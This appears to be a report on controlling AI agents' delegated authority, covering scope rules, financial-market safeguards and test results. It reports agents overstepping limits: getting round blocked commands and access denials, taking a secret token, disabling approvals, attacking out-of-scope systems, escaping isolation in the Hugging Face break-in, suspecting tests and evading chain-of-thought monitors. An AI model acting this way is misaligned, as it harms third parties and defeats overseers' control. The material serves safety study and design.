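Here P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects those controls allow, α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Suppose the policy permits paying Marsh $1,200, but the system issues a token that allows any payment. The allowed effects then include a payment to a stranger, which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the check fails before any money moves.

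Software can run this check only if the policy is written in a simple enough language, someone has accurately described the effects of every tool, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The descriptions would need continual updating, since a tool may start sending data to another company without any visible change. A proof also takes the policy P as given, so it can show that the bank enforces P faithfully, but not that P matches what the manager meant.

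### What remains unsolved

Zhou and Zhang's survey, published in November 2026, describes several problems as open even where the individual mechanisms work. One is that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent does it. An agent writing a report could analyse the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. A system that checked only the second plan would treat permission to share the records as necessary for the task. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan that fits the permissions it already has. But an agent may have to explore before it can compare plans, so somebody has to decide how much it may read while doing so.

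An agent can also drop the limits on an approval when summarizing it. If a manager approves sending a report to one customer, the agent may tell another agent only that "the report is approved". Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each such statement to the original approval, but this becomes difficult when agents combine and rewrite material from many sources.

A spending limit is hard to apply when the company doesn't know whether a payment went through. Suppose the bank stops responding just after the agent has asked it to pay Marsh. If the company treats the $1,200 as unspent, the agent may pay twice, but if it holds the money back indefinitely, other invoices may go unpaid. Only some banks can cancel a request, recognise a repeated one or report what happened. An AI agent also makes repeated requests harder to recognise, because it may change its plan after a failure and send two payments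 of $600 instead.

Researchers also lack good tests for comparing these systems. An agent can complete a task safely while holding far more authority than it needs, and a normal test run won't reveal the excess because the agent never uses it. Zhou and Zhang want tests that measure both what an agent did and what its permissions would have let it do. These tests would change the grant, interrupt services and offer the agent more than one way to finish the task.

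## Do AI agents stay within the scope they are given?

Software can hold an agent to a list of payees or a maximum amount, but it usually can't check whether an action serves the purpose it was permitted for. The principal therefore also relies on the agent to stay within its scope when nothing forces it to. AI developers have written down how they want agents to behave in that situation, and they and outside testers have begun to measure how often agents behave that way.

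### OpenAI's rule on scope

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a rule on scope to the document in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act for users. It compared the agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work.

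The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) required the agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data opened), and when it must stop and ask. A product's design can establish that understanding, as when a programmer turns on a setting that lets a coding assistant edit files directly. Otherwise, the agent can propose terms. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights, a hotel, transport, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and invites corrections.

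OpenAI suggested recording the terms in a form that software can check, with five fields. The company with the accounts-payable agent could fill them in like this:

- `allowed_tools`: the accounting system and the bank's payment service
- `latest_time`: 31 March
- `max_cost`: $50,000
- `tool_constraints`: listed suppliers only, at most $5,000 per invoice
- `additional_details`: the payments must settle approved invoices.

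The purpose goes in the fifth and last field, which is free text, because none of the other four can hold it. A payment system could enforce those four fairly mechanically, but someone or something would have to interpret the fifth.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. This rules out a grant with no end date, but OpenAI set no maximum length, so a user could set the timer for ten years.

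Some activities fall outside any scope unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them, like the reserved powers in a power of attorney. OpenAI's examples are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification. An agent that delegates must make sure that its sub-agents, and any agents they use in turn, work under the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Even under the same scope, sub-agents can each spend the same budget unless something tracks their total spending.

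The strictest part of the rule forbids the agent from leaving its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent has to explain the problem and ask for a wider scope. Agency law is more relaxed and would let Ruth pay a courier to bring a part at night without asking anyone. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI accepts implicit agreement, and a user and an agent might both assume that a small delivery charge is allowed. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions.

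Another rule in the same text, which matters for interpreting tests, is that the agent should act as if its side effects will be real, even if it's probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

OpenAI replaced this version in stages, and the release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the scope rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made a larger revision that reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, as well as faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to the release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI also revised the guidance on side effects. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model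 Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on the model's character and judgement, and prescribes no scope record or timer. One of the standards it lists for a conscientious professional is staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. It also asks Claude to use its power with restraint, to refuse power it shouldn't have, and to cooperate with the people and procedures that can hold it to account or take the power away.

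When Claude meets an obstacle such as a refused permission or a failed test, Anthropic wants it to be wary of reasoning that would let it finish the task anyway, especially the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply or that the situation isn't real. It is better for Claude to report that the task can't be done as specified than to get around a safeguard.

Anthropic expects to widen the range of things AI systems may do on their own as its trust in them grows. It considers giving them irrevocable authority over high-stakes matters a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible.

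OpenAI's scope rule is closer to a contract, while Anthropic's text is closer to advice for a trusted employee. Both companies use these documents mainly to shape training, so neither can block a payment. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

### Testing whether agents respect boundaries

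The most detailed published tests of whether agents stay within scope come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in situations where going outside their scope would help them finish the job.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
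| Access warning | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Planted shortcut | Mounting a substantial attack on a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following unauthorised instructions found there | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Any unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office work with a confirmation policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

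In the blocked-command test, a second model refused a request by the agent and told it not to try anything similar. In most of its failures, Sol tried nearly the same command again. In 0.3% of cases, Sol went further and exploited gaps in a badly configured review system.

The access warnings came from the working environment instead, for example as an "access denied" error, with no instruction about what to do next. Astra looked for a way around the limit in 19% of cases, its worst result in the table. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off additional safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, most office software uses "access denied" messages to show users a limit.

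In the planted-shortcut test, OpenAI gave agents very hard hacking exercises and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that wasn't part of the target. OpenAI didn't tell the agents to leave that infrastructure alone, because it wanted to see whether they would recognise the limit themselves. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

The office tests used messaging, email, web browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes easy. The confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to ask the user first, cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Ordinary work contains fewer traps than these tests did, but 4.3% would still be high for an agent with access to a bank account.

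An agent can also leave its scope because of a prompt injection, in which a stranger's instructions turn it into a confused deputy. Gray Swan, a security company, tested the models against 1,810 selected attacks of this kind. The estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can usually make more than fifteen attempts.

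### Replaying 54,000 coding tasks

To estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, which tests full of traps can't show, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the tools, so nothing real could break. An automated monitor graded each turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Grade 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

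Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither received a grade 4 flag. Less serious flags, at grades 1 and 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

OpenAI describes several serious cases involving Astra. In one, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper that would monitor failing code checks, fix the tests and merge the changes under set conditions. Astra turned on every available action in the helper's chat, source-control and task systems, switched off approval for individual actions, and put the helper on a schedule. This gave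 the helper a nearly open-ended standing permission, although the user had asked for one with a specific purpose.

The rates are low, but they are per task. At 0.063%, an organisation running 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six serious flags daily.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the replays were realistic but not perfect. A judge asked to tell the original run from Astra's replay chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, whereas perfect imitation would give 50%. Second, Astra's reasoning suggested that it was being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

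That check works only for suspicions the model writes down. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the same report that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating material there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra writing down less incriminating reasoning rather than behaving better. This matters more for concealment and overstated results than for serious cases such as taking a token or disabling a safeguard, which are visible in the actions themselves.

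### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other language models simulated all the tools, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

According to OpenAI, the institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. Astra tried to get malicious code accepted into open-source projects, for example by inventing identities and making honest contributions first to earn the developers' trust. When the institute reworded the scope to exclude the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

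This is the clearest measurement so far of how well a stated limit works without enforcement. Changing only the wording, with the same model and incentive, cut the rate by a factor of about thirty. The rate didn't fall to zero, and a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. Requiring an agent to ask for approval does very little if the agent then treats an automatic reply as consent.

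Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The institute can't yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real environments. However, other models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before real security incidents. OpenAI's 2025 rule to treat side effects as real was written for this situation, and under it, suspecting that the targets are fake does not excuse an attack.

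These results seem at odds with the planted-shortcut test, in which Astra never attacked anything outside its task. Both tests used hard hacking problems with a tempting shortcut and didn't spell out the limit, yet the rate was zero in the planted-shortcut test and 12% in this one. OpenAI warns that its zero covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise. It built the test after a real break-in earlier that summer. It didn't train on copies of the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training.

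Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of Astra's alignment or misalignment.

Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model and chose the tests, the comparison and the settings. They may still be accurate, since OpenAI also published the 19%, the 12% and Apollo's objection, none of which makes it look good. Customers can't rerun the 54,218 tasks because they are OpenAI's internal work, and OpenAI cautions that they don't directly measure safety outside the company. No comparable figures exist for an agent that has run a company's payments for a year.

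Good scores may not carry over to the next model either. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was within a month of Astra's launch. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over this problem and that a newer version can be worse at keeping to its scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

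### What failed in the incidents of 2026

Several agents acted outside their scope on real systems in 2026, mostly during security tests. The controls failed in different ways, and each failure needs a different fix, although press reports tend to describe all of these cases as agents "going rogue".

#### A permission wider than the purpose

In the summer of 2026, some agents that the AI Security Institute was testing on simulated networks began acting on the real internet. Abdullahi reports 19 such actions in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI models*. Most involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case an agent tried to plant a harmful contribution in an open-source project and posed as a second reviewer who approved it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had never before seen an agent deceive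 someone in the real world so severely without being prompted to.

The agents didn't break out of anything, because their permission covered the whole internet, even though its purpose was to solve an exercise on a closed network. The programmer Willison quotes AISI's statement that internet access was "a deliberate part" of the set-up. AISI had also turned off some of the developers' cyber-security safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. Willison found the outcome unsurprising in those conditions, while AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". AISI can't tell whether the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

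Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that some dated back to April. If the misconfiguration let the agents reach systems that the testers thought were out of reach, Anthropic accidentally gave them a permission wider than its purpose, whereas the British institute did so deliberately.

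The repair in both cases is least privilege, with the agent able to reach only the simulated network.

#### A purpose stated but not enforced

Astra's use of the Slack token is a clear example, although it happened in a simulation. The user had stated a purpose, to investigate duplicate notifications, but nothing prevented the agent from taking the token or checked afterwards whether reading Slack messages as another service was part of the job. The same is true of Vuppala's assistant, which tried to grant access to data instead of filing a request for it.

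Better wording seems to reduce this kind of failure, since attacks fell from 60 to 2. To stop the rest, the principal has to enforce the limit in software, for example by keeping the service's token where the debugging agent can't read it.

#### An enforced limit that the agents defeated

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got around those controls. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

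ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access and that the roughly 1,200 agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another. The agents found a way to communicate, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they then used exposed credentials in attacks on Hugging Face and one other service. They were trying to solve the tasks in the evaluation. The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

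The agents in this incident got past real technical limits. As in the other incidents, the credentials worked for whoever held them. Credentials tied to one user and one purpose would have been less useful to an agent that had already escaped. A principal facing agents like these needs several independent limits, since any one of them may fail.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes further incidents, in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites that summer. How to classify these incidents depends on how the agents reached the sites. If their training environment had open internet access for an unrelated reason, the permission was too wide. If they got around a network filter, they bypassed an enforced limit. Preventing a repeat requires knowing which happened, and that can't be determined from the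 mere fact that an agent reached a government site.

### Does better training make broad grants safer?

The comparison between Sol and Astra supports the view that more capable models stay within scope more reliably. Astra is the more capable model, and it overstepped less often on every boundary test in the table. If that trend continued, a principal could leave more to the agent's judgement, as one does with an experienced employee. OpenAI leans this way. In the system card, it calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm at this scale and adds that "there is no substitute for this".

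IT Brief UK reports that, after its own incident, the AI Security Institute is reviewing its evaluations so that containment doesn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. The institute is also tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen.

Training changes how often an agent oversteps, while enforced limits change how much damage an overstep can do. Astra had about half as many serious flags per task as Sol, but it is also OpenAI's first model at what the company calls the Critical level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a new model oversteps half as often but each overstep does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much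 the damage per overstep has changed.

Principals may also respond to a better agent by giving it more to do. If a company halves its agent's error rate but triples the number of tasks, the agent will make more errors than before. Similarly, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the persistence that makes models useful when they work alone for long periods also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

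The agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed little restraint and got through a technical barrier. The incident is therefore a strong argument against relying on an agent's restraint, and also an argument against relying on a single barrier. An agent that can defeat its technical limits has to be restrained partly by its training. An organisation with weaker security than OpenAI's has even less reason to assume that its barriers would hold against a similar model.

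The choice is easier for the accounts-payable agent because it needs no hacking tools and the bank that enforces its $5,000 limit is outside the company's systems. The company can use both sensible training and an enforced cap, and the cap has little downside. Training matters most for the part of the purpose that the bank can't check, such as whether a $4,000 transfer settles an invoice or makes a loan. The British simulation suggests that a company should state that part explicitly too, even to a well-trained agent.

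Another difficulty with relying on training is that the evidence for it may become harder to collect. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, but expects to have much less confidence soon in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour if later models continue in the same direction. A principal could then see fewer violations without knowing whether the agent had become more trustworthy or only harder to monitor, whereas a payment limit at the bank would work the same way in either case.

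## What changes when agents act faster than people can watch?

People with broad authority have always worked slowly, which has limited the harm they could do. The messengers who searched John Entick's house took four hours, so they could not have searched all of London in a week. People also get tired, expect wages and hesitate over orders that look wrong, and a manager who changes her mind can call them back. A ruler with enough staff could still do terrible things, but other people often had time to object.

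Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model* that office computer security also assumed a person at a device, working at human speed. Bucci and colleagues write that a person who loses her authority halfway through a task stops, but an agent that can't refer the matter to someone carries on.

### How speed multiplies exposure

The harm to expect under a grant before someone withdraws it is roughly

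E = r × t × p × L

where r is the number of actions per hour, t is the hours until someone notices a problem and revokes the grant, p is the share of actions that are harmful, and L is the average loss from a harmful action.

Suppose a large online shop gets 0.5% of its refunds wrong and loses $100 on each mistake. Someone compares the refunds with the returned goods at the end of each eight-hour day.

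| Who pays the refunds | Refunds per hour | Expected loss before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 12 | $48 |
| One agent | 600 | $2,400 |
| A hundred copies of the agent, under one grant | 60,000 | $240,000 |

The agent is no more careless than the clerk, but the shop would have to notice and stop the agent's errors within ten minutes to limit exposure to $48. If a hundred copies of the agent were running, the shop would have about six seconds.

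Speed matters much less when the amount of work is fixed. If the shop has only 96 refunds to pay, the agent finishes them in ten minutes and loses the same $48 as a clerk who takes all day. Potential losses grow when the shop uses the agent to do far more than its clerks did, or when a fault or a thief makes the agent send payments the shop does not owe.

### Copies make the same mistakes

The formula gives an average, which can mislead when many copies of one agent work at once. If the hundred copies made mistakes independently, they would get about 2,400 of the day's 480,000 refunds wrong, and nearly always between 2,300 and 2,500. But copies of one model tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. In the extreme case, they make no mistakes on 199 days out of 200, and on the remaining day, perhaps after a change to the returns policy, they get every refund wrong. The loss still averages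 $240,000 a day, but all $48 million of it falls on that one day.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. In the extreme case, the shop has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes in its first hundred days. An error-free record from a hundred copies is therefore much weaker evidence than the same record from a hundred clerks, who could each have gone wrong in a different way. But shared mistakes are easier to fix, because one correction applies to every copy.

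### How much can a reviewer see?

A reviewer who takes a minute to judge a refund can check all the work of a clerk who issues twelve refunds an hour. If an agent issues 600 an hour, she can check at most 60 of them, or a tenth. The refunds she misses in one day would take her another nine working days to check.

Suppose she picks refunds at random and always recognises a wrong one. Each wrong refund has a 10% chance of reaching her, so on average the agent has made ten by the time she sees the first, at a cost of $1,000. If she can review c actions an hour, the average loss by then is

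(r ÷ c) × L

The loss in this formula doesn't depend on the error rate, because rarer errors take longer to find but also do damage more slowly. For the hundred copies, the loss is $100,000. The shop could hire ten reviewers to check everything a single agent does and might still save money, since the agent does the work of fifty clerks. Checking all hundred copies would take a thousand reviewers.

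The reviewer could look at the largest refunds first, or let software choose which ones she sees. Either is better than choosing at random if improper refunds stand out, but a thief can keep each refund small to avoid attention.

Random checks also deter employees from cheating, but they probably won't deter an AI agent, so checking a sample of its work mostly measures how often it makes mistakes. The shop can rely on later review instead of a limit set in advance only if it can undo the mistakes or tolerate those made before it finds the first one.

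### From noticing to stopping

It can take a long time to notice a problem, and longer to stop it. OpenAI did not see signs of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until six days after it had ended. Even when a company does notice, cancelling the agent's credential may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agent may have used the credential to create other credentials or to start jobs that no longer check it, and these keep working after the original is cancelled.

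Short-lived credentials limit the delay, but the harm an agent can do before one expires still depends on its speed. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a credential with 60 seconds left allows 60 more operations at one per second, a typical human rate, and 600,000 at 10,000 per second. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting credentials by number of operations instead of by time. An agent whose credential is good for 50 operations can perform at most 50 more after its principal revokes its authority, however fast it works. It then has to request a new credential, which the system refuses.

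Parakhin simulated an agent making 100 requests per unit of time. A credential that lasted 60 units let 6,000 unauthorised requests through. Cancelling the credential immediately still let 500 through, because the cancellation took five units to arrive. Limiting the credential to 50 operations let only 50 through. These results mostly follow from the speeds and delays Parakhin chose, and they don't show how the design would work in a real company. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so a hundred copies of the agent, each with its own credential, could perform 5,000 operations. And if nobody has noticed a problem, nothing prompts the system to refuse the next credential.

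### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading caused by a software fault. Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The software wasn't an AI agent, but it had standing authority to trade with Knight's money. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

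1. Knight's software took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and didn't test Power Peg again.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran the software, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
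3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up and kept sending orders to exchanges, because nothing told it that the customers' orders were complete.
4. While the software was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't have. The average loss was only about $115 per trade, which a stockbroker would hardly notice from a clerk's single mistake, but the software made about 1,500 trades a second.

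Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in about a second at that day's average pace, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. No software compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

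Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, so faster notice alone would not have saved the firm. The losses continued because the software kept trading while people looked for the cause and decided what to do, and their first repair made the problem worse.

### Checks before the trade

The SEC had already made a rule against this kind of accident. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

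Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, without any checks. When the SEC proposed a rule to address this, it cited Southwest Securities, whose client far exceeded its credit limits in 2009. The exchange warned Southwest during the day, but the broker couldn't respond in time and reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

The market access rule requires a broker to have automatic controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. According to *Market Access*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, the rule effectively ended unchecked access.

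The rule was in force when Knight's software failed, but Knight hadn't complied with it. Its chief executive had signed the required annual certificate five months earlier, even though no automatic control enforced a limit on the firm's total trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* finds that the rule's checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Dealers who offer to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices, so they lost less to traders with newer information, and shares became easier to trade. This is good evidence that a small delay for checking can be acceptable even in a very fast market. The paper doesn't measure how many accidents the rule has prevented.

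A mistake at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, under similar British rules, tested several kinds of control at once. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

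Another British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, published a *Final Notice* (2024) that explains why some controls failed. Traders could override the system's soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The order set off 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without reading them all. One monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, didn't react to 284 alerts. The trader discovered the mistake after about 15 minutes.

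The hard blocks worked, but Citigroup had set some of them too loosely and had none in London on the total value of an order. Its New York desk had one, and the regulator found that a similar block in London would have stopped the whole order. The warnings had much less effect because they depended on people paying attention.

### Pausing a whole market

Circuit breakers automatically stop trading to give people time to think. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The first two pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

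The 7% circuit breaker stopped the market four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index reached the trigger one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the pauses seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the exchanges' trade body, the WFE, found that traders tended to hold back before a pause, despite fears that they would rush to sell, and that prices steadied afterwards.

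Exchanges and trading firms produced most of this evidence about their own system. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without the pauses, and central banks were intervening in the same weeks. On 16 March the index finished the day 12% down, well below the level that had triggered the pause, but on 18 March it recovered to finish the day 5.2% down. The evidence that the breakers worked mechanically and didn't cause panic is much stronger than the evidence that they made the falls smaller.

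The shop could use a similar breaker to stop all hundred copies if refunds in any ten minutes reached twice the usual amount. It would need to test the breaker before relying on it. One exchange's proposal to make the market's breakers permanent included a duty to take part in industry-wide tests and to report on every pause, according to the SEC.

### Permissions that keep up

Software can check and issue permissions as fast as agents act, which weakens the old argument that asking for permission takes too long. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check. At that rate, 600 checks take about 32 seconds of computing time, while a manager who spent a minute on each would need ten hours. A company can therefore issue a new, narrow grant for every task an agent does, even if it could never have done so for a clerk.

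Silverlock proposes that staff define one template for each type of task, however often the task runs. Software uses the template to issue a credential that expires when the task ends. The software also checks every action and can remove permissions while the agent works. In Silverlock's example, an agent collects a payment company's report each night, compares it with the firm's ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the agent receives any confidential data from the ledgers, the system blocks its connections to the payment company and to outside support staff, but the agent can still post the summary. An agent can copy a table in moments, so a person watching the logs would probably be too late to stop a leak.

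The design comes from Cloudflare, which sells network controls. It depends on all the agent's traffic passing through those controls, and a mistake in a template would affect every task that uses it. If the permission system fails, it should refuse requests, as Silverlock recommends, but then all the agents stop working.

Expiry dates can pass from one agent to the next automatically. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission an expiry date that an agent can shorten but not extend when delegating. Choosing how long a permission should last is harder. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential may expire halfway through a task or outlast it, and that a call that is valid as the first step may not be valid as the fiftieth. They would therefore track the number of actions and the state of the task as well as time.

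### When waiting costs more than the error

In some work, a delay does more damage than a wrong action. Suppose security software suspects that an intruder controls an employee's laptop. It could disconnect the laptop at once or wait half an hour for an analyst. Nine out of ten alarms are false, and disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, while a real intruder does $10,000 of damage an hour.

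- Disconnecting at once costs an average of 0.9 × $200 = $180 per alarm in needless interruptions.
- Waiting costs an average of 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 per alarm in damage.

The company does better to let the software act alone, even though the software is usually wrong. Similarly, if share dealers approved each order by hand, faster traders would take advantage of their outdated prices.

These are good reasons to give authority in advance, but they don't require open-ended permission. The security software could have permission to disconnect at most twenty laptops a day, for two hours each, and do nothing else. That limit would stop a faulty detector from cutting off the whole staff, but it would also stop the software from containing a real attack on 300 laptops unless someone raised the limit in time. Bucci and colleagues accept that a system may sometimes have to act without confirming its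 authority, as in emergencies and safety-critical work, but they want designers to choose and justify those exceptions explicitly.

### Which limits hold at speed?

The company whose agent has permission to "manage our payments" can lose at most $500,000, including its overdraft. Suppose a fault makes every payment wrong, and each one loses the company $1,000. The table shows the company's losses under different safeguards if a clerk, an agent or a hundred copies of the agent made the payments.

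| Safeguard | Clerk (12 an hour) | Agent (600 an hour) | Hundred copies (60,000 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices and stops it after eight hours | $96,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Someone notices and stops it after ten minutes | $2,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Authority lapses after five minutes without a newly approved invoice | $1,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Software allows 20 payments an hour in all, and someone notices after eight hours | $96,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
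| Software allows $50,000 in all | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Software stops all payments after five that match no invoice | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Only the last two limits give the same result at every speed. Expiry helps because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but permissions have to expire sooner as agents get faster. A rate limit caps actions per hour, which gives people time to notice a problem, but the company gives up some of the speed it wanted. The automatic stop allows a few unmatched payments because deposits and refunds may have no invoice. It works only if the fault hasn't also corrupted the list of invoices.

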